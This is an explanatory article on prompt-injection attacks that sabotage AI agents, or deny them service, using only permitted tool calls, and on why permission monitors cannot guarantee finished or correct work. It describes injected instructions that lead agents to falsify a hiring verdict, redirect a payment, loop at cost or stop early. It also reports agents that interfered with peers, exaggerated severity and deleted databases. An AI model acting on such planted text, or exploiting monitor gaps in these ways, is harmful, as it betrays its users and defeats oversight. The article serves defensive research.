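# Sabotage and denial of service against AI agents through permitted actions

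## How agents act, and how their permissions are set

Sabotage and denial of service through permitted actions are attacks on an AI agent that work without making it do anything forbidden. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file reader, a mail client or a payment service, and reading what they return. The attacker plants text where the agent will read it. The agent then stops halfway, repeats steps until the bill is large, destroys a file it needs or produces wrong results. The task allows each of the steps the agent takes, so a permission check does not block them.

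### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to compile interview feedback into a file called interview_summary.md. The task comes from a benchmark that *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to test a policy engine of the same name. The agent's model produces only text, so it cannot open a feedback file by itself. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, passes it text and can run or refuse its tool calls.

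*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments (for example, "read the first interviewer's notes"). The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message.

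*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents the same loop as a short algorithm. Let o₀ be the user's request, A the agent and E the environment in which the tools run. At step i the agent produces an action, cᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁). If cᵢ is a tool call, the environment returns a new observation, oᵢ = E(cᵢ), and the next step begins. Otherwise, the task ends and the agent returns its output. If a call fails, the error message becomes part of oᵢ and the run continues. If the run reaches a cap on the number of steps, it ends and the task counts as failed.

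In this algorithm, each action depends on what the last tool returned, so whoever wrote that text influences what the agent does next. Apart from the cap, only the model's own output ends the loop.

Running the loop also costs money, because providers bill by the token, the unit of text that models read and write, which is roughly a short word or part of one. Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex contains the whole of the previous one, so the input keeps growing, and an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. The harness limits the expense by reusing earlier computation, and it replaces the history with a shorter version once the history passes a set length.

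### Why outside text can steer an agent

The user's request and the contents of a feedback file reach the model through the same prompt. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the resulting weakness to language models having no formal way to tell instructions from data. Harnesses label parts of the prompt by role to indicate how much weight the model should give each part, but the model follows this ranking only with some probability, so the labels can't guarantee that it will ignore instructions in the file.

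An injection (in full, indirect prompt injection) is a set of instructions that someone other than the user or developer plants in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or a tool result. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that these attacks often harm the user.

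Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents would lose too much useful behavior if they ignored every instruction they found in data. An agent asked to summarize a software issue may read on the page that the issue depends on another one, and may sensibly decide to summarize both. Agents also have to act on tool documentation, which is outside text too. Whether a change of plan is helpful or harmful depends on where the text came from and how far it alters the task, but current agents are poor at determining where an instruction came from. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input.

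The NIST taxonomy lists at least three kinds of harm from injection:

- Availability: the system stops being useful to its legitimate users. Examples are an agent that takes on a slow background task before answering, or one that no longer uses a tool it needs.
- Integrity: the system produces untrustworthy content or does the attacker's task. Researchers have induced wrong summaries and the suppression of sources, often in ways the user may not notice.
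- Privacy: the system leaks information, for example by forwarding a user's mail.

Sabotage and denial of service are threats to availability and integrity. For an agent, availability means the work gets done on time and at an acceptable cost. Integrity means files and results are correct and nobody has altered them except as intended.

### Least privilege, one task at a time

Because models can't be relied on to resist injection, developers also restrict what an agent can do, whatever the model proposes. The principle behind this appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also wanted systems to start with no access and add permissions, rather than start with full access and list exceptions. *From Attack Surface to Defense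 Architecture* (2026) quotes both principles to show how far coding agents depart from them. Once installed, a coding agent has its operator's access to files, credentials and the network, and it then reads text from untrusted repositories and issue trackers.

A developer of conventional software can work out the minimum privileges it needs once. A phone app does a fixed job, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, so its developer can declare its permissions at installation and an outsider can compare them with the code. The privileges a general-purpose agent needs change with the task. If the user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a code-hosting service, it needs access only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, it no longer needs to write.

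Least privilege for an agent therefore requires a task-specific policy, a set of rules derived from one user request that defines which tool calls are allowed. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes a fair case that setting permissions by task is easier for agents than for people. Companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could issue an employee new ones for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute the permissions when the work is assigned.

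### How software infers a policy from a request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes using another language model to read the user's request and write the rules for the agent. This policy model also reads the tool documentation and some context that the developer has decided to trust, such as the user's name and the date. It gives a reason for each rule. The agent starts work and opens its first email or web page only after the rules are written. The arrangement's security depends on this order, which keeps the attacker's text from reaching the policy model and affecting the rules.

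One example is a request to get unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The policy model produced a rule that allowed sending mail only from the current user, only to addresses at the user's workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbade deleting mail altogether.

How much context to trust is a matter of judgement. More context gives the policy model a better idea of what the task needs, but it also gives an attacker more places to hide instructions. Even an email address can be long enough to contain them. Tiffany and colleagues are stricter and show their policy model only the request and the tool documentation.

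Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the rules can be no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants and which actions the task requires. Isolation makes this harder because a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email" reveals almost nothing about the actions required, and the policy model cannot read the email.

Shi and colleagues address that problem by letting a model revise the policy as tool results come in. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old rules with the new. A revision that only removes permissions takes effect at once, while one that adds any permission needs explicit approval. In their tests on AgentDojo, 6% of the revisions needed approval. However, untrusted text now reaches the model that writes the rules, so the system relies heavily on the approver, and one setting approves everything automatically.

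The early evidence on inferred policies is encouraging but limited. Tsai and Bagdasarian ran a simple agent on 20 file and email tasks. On average, it completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with inferred policies, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned every change. They also planted an email asking for certain security messages to be forwarded. Under the inferred policies, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The tasks were invented and the model is now old, so the results show that the approach can work but provide little evidence of how well it works with current agents.

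### The reference monitor and three grades of policy

A policy needs a reference monitor to enforce it, a component that checks every proposed action and blocks those the policy forbids. The term comes from operating systems. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of a NIST security control, requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough for people to analyse and test.

In an agent, the natural place for the monitor is between the model and the tools. Shi and colleagues observe that all of an agent's outside effects pass through tool calls, and a tool call has a name and typed arguments that a program can compare with a rule. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) likewise argue for deciding whether to allow each call, instead of granting one broad credential at the start. If the rules are ordinary code,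 the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer, whatever the model has read. When the monitor refuses a call, it normally returns an error or a reason, and the agent can try something else.

In practice, it takes some care to make sure the monitor is always invoked. Bolin mentions that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

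A monitor can enforce only the rules that its policy language can express. The simplest task-specific policy is an allowlist, a list of tools that the agent may use with any arguments. For the interview task, the list would contain one tool for reading files and one for writing them. The agent could not send an email, but it could overwrite any file that the writing tool can access.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example in which an allowlist does not help. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes scheduled payment number 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. An injection in the notice tells the agent to change payment number 6 instead, so that the money goes to the attacker. Both calls use the same tool, so a monitor that checks only tool names must allow both or block both.

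Rules on arguments can distinguish such calls. For the interview task, a policy with these rules lets the agent read files in the feedback folder and write interview_summary.md, and blocks everything else. This is about as tight as a policy written in advance can be, and it works because the request names the output file.

A user's request often leaves out the values that a rule needs to check. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, the user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The recipient and the amount appear only in the transaction history, so a rule fixed before the agent reads that history cannot specify either. A stateful policy, whose rules depend on earlier steps, can require the agent to list the transactions first and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount found in that list. In the interview task, a stateful rule could block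 the summary until the agent has opened every feedback file. The monitor uses data that an attacker may have altered, but that data cannot change the check itself.

Even so, Tiffany and colleagues concede that in general no policy allows only the actions that serve the user. Some requirements depend on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, and are hard to express as exact rules. The interview task has the same difficulty, because its policy specifies which file the agent may write but does not restrict the wording of the summary.

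### AgentDojo and its three measures

Much of the evidence on injection comes from AgentDojo, a test suite that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Across these four settings there are 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to the attacker or booking the most expensive hotel. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code grades each case by inspecting the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

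They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Utility under attack is the measure most directly relevant to availability, and Debenedetti and colleagues interpret it as a form of robustness to denial of service. In their 2024 tests, most models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under a generic attack. That attack was designed to complete the attacker's own task, so the lost utility was a by-product. An attack designed to disrupt the agent might reduce utility by more or less. Utility under attack should also be compared with benign utility, because an agent that fails a task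 without an attack will usually fail it under attack too.

AgentDojo is still in use. In 2026, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* applied it to 13 models from six providers, and Tiffany and colleagues ran all 97 of its tasks. However, if a monitor would have allowed the attacker's payment but the model never proposed it, AgentDojo records no failure. To test permissions directly, Sharma and colleagues presented five defences with calls that the tasks did not need and counted what each would allow, weighted by potential harm. Two of the defences differed by less than 0.009 in permissiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks completed.

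## What counts as an attack within permissions

We can define an attack within permissions exactly by comparing two sets of runs. A run consists of the agent's tool calls on one request, what they return and the final message. P is the set of runs the policy permits, and U is the set of runs that do what the user wanted. Tiffany and colleagues make the same comparison between permitted and appropriate sequences of tool calls, but leave out the final message because their monitor has no access to it. The idea of an appropriate action goes back to Tsai and Bagdasarian, who wanted every action to have a justification that fits its context and purpose.

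An ideal policy would make P and U equal. In practice, P contains some runs that U does not. An attack within permissions is one of these runs, caused by text that an attacker planted.

P, the set of permitted call sequences, is usually very large. If a policy consists of fixed rules on single calls, P contains every finite sequence of allowed calls, in any order and with any number of repeats. This includes the empty sequence, in which the agent replies at once without making any calls. A stateful policy makes P smaller because its rules apply to whole sequences. However, the monitor must allow or block each call before the run ends, so it allows any call that could still be part of a permitted sequence, and an agent that stops halfway through such a sequence breaks no rule.

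A run can therefore end outside U even if every step was good. The agent may take a step that spoils the result or stop before the task is done.

Whether a run belongs to U depends on what the user wanted, which can't be determined from the action alone. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined all 45 attacker goals in AgentDojo and WASP, a similar test suite for web agents. For every goal, one author found an ordinary situation in which a user might ask for the same action. For example, changing the recipient of a recurring payment is theft if hostile text prompts it, but routine if the user's billing details have changed. The same author wrote all the scenarios, but they only have to be plausible for the argument to hold.

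### Four ways to spoil a summary

In the interview task, the policy lets the agent read files in the feedback folder and write interview_summary.md. Tiffany and colleagues tested their policies against a hijacked agent, which they assume will propose whatever tool calls an attacker wants. One of the attacker's goals was to change a candidate's rejection into a "strong hire". The table adds three cruder outcomes that the same policy allows.

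| Outcome | What the agent does | Why the policy allows it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | Reads a few files and ends the run | The rules limit calls but never require one | Availability |
| Endless rereading | Opens the same files over and over | Every call reads a file in the feedback folder | Availability, through delay and cost |
| Rubbish in place of the summary | Writes a good summary, then overwrites it | Both calls write to the named file | Integrity |
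| A rejection reported as a strong hire | Writes one plausible summary with a false verdict | The rules do not cover the wording | Integrity |

A stricter policy that allowed one read of each file and a single write would stop the agent from rereading forever or overwriting a good summary. But an agent may have a good reason to open a file twice, for instance if the harness has shortened its history since the first read. With only one write, it also could not correct its own mistakes, and that write could still contain rubbish.

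The false verdict is the hardest of the four to catch, because the file has the right name and looks like a summary. Tiffany and colleagues' policies can use a second model to check whether a text is faithful to its source. In their security tests, they assumed that an attacker could fool this check too, because the second model also reads untrusted text. This is a worst-case assumption, and a real check might catch some false summaries.

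### Related problems

Attacks within permissions overlap with several other security problems, and researchers do not always use the same names for them.

**Privilege escalation** traditionally means gaining access one should not have. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard cases, in which a user exploits a software bug to reach another user's resources or to gain full control of the machine. In the interview attacks, the agent uses only the access its task requires, so there is no privilege escalation in this sense.

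For agents, however, Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation much more broadly, as any action outside the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request. An action includes its arguments, so writing rubbish or a false verdict counts. Stopping early does not count because it adds no action. Read literally, the definition also excludes endless rereading, since the repeated call is already in the set. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance, which makes the definition hard to enforce.

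Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) extend the term differently in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to search for news and email a summary. If false information from a web page ends up in the email, they count this as privilege escalation because the attacker now controls part of what the user sends. By their usage, the false verdict could also be privilege escalation if it came from a feedback file that an attacker had altered.

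**Theft through an allowed channel** also uses permitted calls, but the user loses privacy. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an agent that may use a customer's occupation to route a support request but may not send it to a marketing service. Ordinary tool permissions do not distinguish between these uses. In 120 test sessions across five model configurations, the share of sessions in which the model disclosed something it should have withheld ranged from 20.8% to 75.0%, depending on the configuration. The natural defence is to track where data came from and where it may go, but this would not help with the interview summary, where the agent sends the right data to the right file but misreports it.

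**Malicious tools** can cause the same kinds of damage through their own code. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 harmful behaviors that an attacker can build into a tool, including deleting local files and delaying responses. The agent may call such a tool for a good reason and with the right arguments. A monitor that checks the call cannot detect what the code does afterwards, so defending against this requires vetting or isolating tools. Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools do what their documentation describes.

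**Overloading a model provider** is a different kind of denial of service. Customers attack the provider by sending so many requests, or requests that need so much computation, that the service slows down for everyone. In an attack within permissions, an outsider's text reaches someone else's agent, and the agent's user suffers the delay or pays the bill.

**Unprompted mistakes** can look like attacks. Agents have deleted production databases with no attacker involved. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) describes a milder case, in which a cooking agent asked to order ingredients also adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a certain pan, though nobody told the agent to buy one.

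Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied harmful behavior without any injection. Pairs of agents worked in a simulated software pipeline or security team. Each agent had its own work but also had permission to interfere with the other's. In one condition, the prompt listed an interfering action and its benefit, and rewarded the agent for beating its peer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes of that condition. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 episodes.

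A monitor that enforced the assignments blocked all the interference. But in the security setting, an agent could still take a shared slot from its peer by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, because setting that severity was part of its assigned work. An agent can therefore take permitted but inappropriate actions without an attacker, and a monitor treats a run with such actions the same way whatever caused it. An attacker makes these runs more dangerous because the attacker can choose the most damaging one and try for it repeatedly.

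### Loose policies and unavoidable permissions

A policy may let an attack through because the policy is too loose or because the attack uses a permission the task needs. The policy is too loose if a tighter one could block the harm and still let the agent do the task. Otherwise, protection has to come from something other than the policy.

Tiffany and colleagues found that some policies in their tests were clearly too loose. One specified which scheduled payment the agent could update, but not who should receive the money. Another had the wrong name for a parameter, so the real parameter went unchecked. Comparing the policy with the tool's documentation would have caught that error. The false "strong hire" is different because the agent has to write a verdict, and a false verdict uses the same call as a true one. Most of the attacks their policies still allowed depended on meaning in this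 way.

What counts as unavoidable depends partly on the tools. A rule can check the recipient and amount of a payment, but a tool that runs any Python program takes the program as its argument, and a simple rule cannot check what the program will do. Replacing the broad tool with several narrow ones could allow a tighter policy.

Whether an attack falls within permissions also depends on the request. If a user asks an agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, one of them an attacker, a policy based on that request has to allow both replies. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that future systems ask the user which Bob they meant before generating a policy.

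**Write access to a whole directory** may be a flaw in a policy or a necessity. For the interview summary, it would be a flaw, because the request names one file. Tiffany and colleagues classified several of their policies as imprecise because they restricted writing to a folder or code repository when they could have specified the exact path. When the request is to fix a bug, the agent may have to read the code before anyone knows which files need changing, so a policy written in advance must allow changes to many files. A stateful policy could later narrow which files the agent can change, but the agent would still need freedom over what it writes in those files.

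**A visit to a harmless-looking page** is also hard to classify. One attacker goal in AgentDojo is only to make the agent open a certain web address. A policy that allows other pages is too loose when the user asked for a summary of one named page, but nobody can list the right pages in advance when the user asked for research on the open web. In such cases, Tiffany and colleagues often left reading unrestricted in their policies, which they describe as a trade-off that deployers can adjust. A visit the attacker caused does not serve the user, so the run falls outside U, but the direct harm may be only a wasted step.

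Actions that look minor still matter, because mislabelling an unfinished task can mean that nobody does the work. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two agent designs, with 500 attack cases for each combination. Tampering with ordinary work items, such as mislabelling unfinished tasks, had the highest success rate in most comparisons. The models were more likely to treat attacks as suspicious when they destroyed data or disrupted infrastructure.

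### When a seller sways the choice

In preference manipulation, an attacker persuades an agent to favor one valid option over others. Suppose a user asks for headphones under a certain price, and several products qualify. The policy has to let the agent buy any of them. If text on a seller's page makes the agent choose that seller's product, no rule on price or product type will block the purchase.

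According to *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025), Nestaas and colleagues (2024) showed that subtle changes to a page's text can promote a product in language models' rankings. The effect can cost the user money. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models choose between two products, either headphones or coffee machines, with matching prices, ratings and specifications. One product also had a sentence of marketing, such as a claim about its popularity. The researchers then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

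At equal prices, six of the marketing conditions each won at least 95% of the choices, so they seemed equally strong. Measured in money, their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price. At the top of that range, a user could pay about a fifth more for a nearly identical product. Buecheler and colleagues ran their full set of conditions only on GPT-4o, now an old model, and susceptibility varies a lot between models. In a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to six kinds of manipulation by sellers, while injections often made weaker models send all their payments to the manipulative seller.

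Whether this is an attack depends on what U contains. If U contains every purchase that meets the stated requirements, the run is inside U and nothing has gone wrong. If the user also expects the agent to choose in their interest, a purchase swayed by the seller may fall outside U. Buecheler and colleagues do not call every effect a bias, because a product's popularity may be real evidence of its quality. Other sentences only present the same fact differently. For example, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" conveys no more than "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". But shops use such wording on people too, and most people would call it marketing.

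The formal framework of Siu and colleagues has the same problem. In one of their examples, a recipe page tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use. They consider this a violation, even though paying serves the task, because only the user should decide how to pay. Under their formula for a secure action, however, an agent may follow an instruction from an outside source whenever the resulting action serves the user's objective. This exception is meant to let an agent follow a recipe the user has chosen, but it would also allow the payment instruction. When several actions would complete the task, it also matters who chose between them.

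The clearest attacks are seller's texts that contain commands to the agent or false claims, since few users would accept a choice based on either. Truthful persuasion is less clearly an attack, and a definition that included all of it would also cover much of advertising.

### What Progent leaves out of scope

Shi and colleagues also use preference manipulation to illustrate the limits of Progent, their policy system. They exclude from its scope any attack that stays within the least privilege needed for the task. They also exclude attacks on text output, because Progent controls only tool calls.

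The first exclusion follows from how Progent works. Its approval step controls which permissions the agent can gain, but not how the agent uses the ones it already has. To do the interview task, the agent needs at least permission to read the feedback and write the summary. Those two permissions are enough to cause all four bad outcomes.

Excluding text output leaves out attacks that need no tool call. If the user had asked for the verdict in the chat instead of a file, the agent could have reported a false "strong hire" in its final message, and the monitor would have had nothing to check.

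Other systems have similar limits. Kim and colleagues exclude denial of service and hallucination because, they argue, separate defences can address them. In their formal framework, Siu and colleagues define an attacker who targets confidentiality or integrity, and they do not mention availability. Tiffany and colleagues point out that an injection may lead an agent to stop working or refuse the task. Their system does not intervene in these cases because there is no unauthorized tool call.

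## Why a permission check cannot ensure that work is finished or correct

Tiffany and colleagues write that their policy engine provides safety "but not liveness". The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced this distinction in a 1977 paper on proving programs correct. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as "the agent never writes to any file except interview_summary.md" in the interview task. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually writes the summary". "Safety" in this sense has no special connection with AI safety, and the "bad" thing can be harmless.

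### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both ideas formally. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of program states. If a program ends, its final state repeats forever. A property P is a set of executions. Let σ be an execution, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite sequence of states and β any infinite one.

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
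- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

A violation of a safety property happens at a definite point, and nothing can repair it afterwards. Once the agent has written to a forbidden file, it has broken the rule, whatever it does next. A liveness property has no such point of violation, because an agent that has reread the same file 500 times might still write the summary on its next step.

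A system can satisfy safety properties by doing nothing. Lamport's online tutorial *Liveness* gives the example of processes that must never use a shared resource at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever uses the resource meets this requirement. Similarly, an agent that does nothing violates none of its prohibitions.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A user who asks an agent for an interview summary wants the liveness property that the agent eventually writes a summary, and the safety property that the run never ends with a false one in the file. A permission check cannot guarantee either property, and the reasons differ.

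### The argument about completion

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analyzed which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. It also can't allow a violation that later steps might repair, because the program may stop before taking them. Schneider showed that any policy enforceable under these conditions is a safety property.

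For an agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. A monitor acts when the agent proposes an action, and can then allow or block it.
2. The user's task requires some action, such as writing the summary.
3. An agent that stops before taking that action proposes nothing further.
4. The monitor then has nothing to allow or block, so no rule on actions can make the agent finish.

Stricter rules do not ensure that work is finished. Schneider considers a shop that must serve any customer who has paid. A monitor can forbid the shop from doing anything except serving that customer, but the shop can still close. Similarly, a policy could forbid an agent that has read all the feedback from doing anything except writing the summary, but the agent could still stop before writing it.

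Schneider's monitors end the program at the first violation, whereas an agent can usually try again after a refusal. Schneider found that allowing retries does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies, but retrying can help in practice. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in realistic office software, Tiffany and colleagues found that the agent recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 task runs with a refusal failed. Most of these refusals blocked the one change that the task needed, so the agent either repeated the call or gave up.

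In those runs, which involved no attack, the policies were too strict for some legitimate work. Tightening a policy never breaks a safety property, as Schneider points out, even if the policy then forbids everything. But tightening can remove the last permitted way to finish the task.

### Refusing to let the agent stop

A harness could treat the agent's final message as an action and refuse it until interview_summary.md exists. This is a safety rule, because a violation would be visible when the run ended. It would catch an agent that reads a few files and then reports that it is done.

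After refusing the message, the harness can only query the model again. The model may send another final message, reread the files or write an empty summary. If it never writes the summary, the run continues forever without breaking the rule. A step limit would end the run, but there would still be no summary.

### Deadlines and step limits

Replacing "eventually" with a deadline makes the requirement a safety property, but not one that a monitor can enforce. If the agent must finish within 30 minutes, any violation is detectable at the thirtieth minute. However, as Schneider explains, a monitor can stop a program but not time, so an agent it stops will also miss the deadline.

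*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. One policy in the paper requires a system to deliver within three ticks of a request. A monitor cannot enforce this policy, because the system has not yet broken it after three ticks and the monitor cannot block the fourth tick, which breaks it. A monitor can, however, enforce a ban on logging in for three ticks after a failure, because it can block the login. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) replaces this division with a finer scale of how much control a monitor has over each action.

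A deadline can therefore warn the user that the summary is late, so that someone can act, but it can't produce the summary on time.

A monitor can enforce a limit counted in steps instead of seconds. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from making a 51st tool call unless the summary exists. The monitor can block that call, so the agent never breaks the rule. But the summary may still be missing, and an agent that stops after three calls without writing it also complies.

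### Why a spending limit works

A spending limit is enforceable for the same reason as a step limit. "This run never costs more than 5 dollars" is a safety property, since there would be a definite step at which the total passed 5 dollars. Let B be the limit, s the amount spent so far and c the most that the next step could cost. The monitor allows the step only if

s + c ≤ B.

The step uses at most c, so the new total is at most B. Repeating the check before every step keeps the total within this limit, however long the agent tries to continue.

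The monitor can enforce a spending limit only if it can block every step that costs money and the step's cost, c, is available in advance. For a model call, the harness can bound the cost by counting the input tokens before sending them and capping the length of the reply. A paid tool is harder to control if its price appears only on a later bill. In Basin and colleagues' terms, the monitor can observe that charge but can't prevent it, so the total may exceed the limit.

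When the agent reaches the spending limit, the monitor blocks its next step, which may be the one that writes the summary. If an injection has made the agent spend its budget on rereading files, the user gets no summary, even though the limit has worked as intended by capping the loss at 5 dollars.

### Restarting a stalled agent

A watchdog is a separate program that checks for progress and restarts an agent that has stalled. Unlike a permission check, it can act without waiting for the agent to propose an action.

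Restarting works well against accidental failures. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5, five attempts all fail about 3% of the time. Restarting might also help against an injection, since the same prompt can produce different outputs, as Christodorescu and colleagues note.

But the hostile text is still in the feedback folder, and every new attempt will read it. If the injection reduces p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to 0.01, all five attempts fail about 95% of the time, and the user pays for each of them. The watchdog could leave out a suspicious file, but then the summary would omit an interviewer's opinion. The watchdog also needs a way to tell whether the work is done. It can easily check that a file exists, but a file of rubbish would pass that check.

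If the restarts fail, the watchdog can alert a person. This may be its most valuable function, because somebody then knows the work is missing. The agent or the person still has to do the work.

### Monitors that can add actions

Monitors that can do more than block pose a more serious challenge to the argument. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) described monitors, called edit automata, that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same researchers, extended the theory to programs that may run forever. It proved that edit automata can enforce every computable safety property that allows a program to do nothing, and also some liveness properties.

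The monitor gets its extra power mainly from delaying actions. It holds back the program's actions while reporting to the program that they have succeeded, then releases them all once they form a valid sequence. Databases use a similar method to ensure that a group of changes takes effect completely or not at all. A harness could do the same for the interview task by keeping the summary in a temporary file and publishing it only when every candidate has an entry. If the agent stopped after three candidates, the user would then receive no summary instead of a partial one.

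The theory of Ligatti and colleagues treats doing nothing as valid behavior. They show that an edit automaton therefore cannot enforce a plain requirement that a certain action must occur, because a program that does nothing violates it. It can enforce a weaker requirement, that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit, by holding back every action until the audit happens. Edit automata also respond only to actions that the program attempts, so they cannot insert anything after the program has stopped.

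A monitor with a timer could insert the missing call itself after a long silence, but it would need the text of the summary. In their 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues mention passwords and secret keys as data that a monitor may be unable to produce, and a short program that checks rules cannot write a faithful summary either. A monitor that could read and summarize the feedback would be a second agent, and the same injection might fool it.

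Ligatti and colleagues also observe that a monitor could enforce any property by ignoring the program and always producing the same acceptable actions, though this is often not useful. In the interview task, the monitor could write the same template into interview_summary.md every time. The file would exist but contain no feedback.

A monitor can usefully insert a missing action when it knows in advance what the action should be. For example, it can release a lock that the agent forgot to release, or record that a run failed. But it can't always delay an action. It can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, because the recipient can't reply to an email they haven't received.

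### The argument about correctness

A run that ends with a false summary violates a safety property, so a monitor could block the write if it had a test for recognizing false summaries. Ligatti and colleagues' theorem on monitors that can only stop a program formally requires such a test, in the form of a procedure that determines, for any finite run, whether the run complies.

This leads to a second argument:

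1. Exact rules check the form of a run: which tools the agent calls, with what arguments, in what order and after what results.
2. Whether a summary is correct depends on what its words mean and whether they are faithful to the feedback.
3. The policy cannot fix the right words in advance, because finding out what the feedback says is part of the task. The content has to come from files that an attacker may have altered.
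4. A true summary and a false one can therefore look the same to every rule.
5. Any such policy that allows the true summary also allows the false one.

Let f(r) be everything about a run r that the rules take into account. Suppose r does what the user wanted and r′ does not, but f(r) = f(r′). A policy based on f must then permit both runs or block both. If it blocks both, the agent can't do the task that way.

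A rule can examine the text of the summary, because that text is an argument of the call that writes it, and sometimes this is enough. For example, if every interviewer had to end with "hire" or "no hire", a stateful rule could require the agent to copy those verdicts exactly, which would block a false "strong hire". Code can also check totals, dates and payment amounts against a source.

This reply only narrows the argument. A rule that checks the verdict does not check the paragraph explaining it, and a misleading explanation could do nearly as much harm as a wrong verdict. The source may also be false. If an attacker has changed "no hire" to "hire" in a feedback file, the agent can copy the file perfectly and still misreport the interviewer's opinion. The monitor has access to that opinion only through the altered file.

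Christodorescu and colleagues relate such difficulties to an old problem in computer security called the semantic gap. A monitor may not be able to determine what events mean from what it can observe. The gap is extreme for rules on an agent's clicks and keystrokes, and better-designed tools can reduce it. A language model could judge the meaning of a text directly, but it would sometimes be wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that if a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%.

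### Decisions that hostile text should not change

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, state a separate requirement for an agent's reasoning, which they call judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data that the agent has to read and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be added text that makes no difference to the right answer. The requirement is

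J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ is the data with the text added. For example, an agent reviewing a scientific paper should give it the same score whether or not the paper says that leading experts admire it. Qu and colleagues find that Progent and similar systems do not enforce this, because a biased review needs no unauthorized tool call.

A more basic obstacle is that the equation compares two runs, one with the added text and one without, while a monitor observes only one. Schneider showed that monitors cannot enforce rules on information flow exactly, because whether one value influenced another also depends on what would have happened in other runs.

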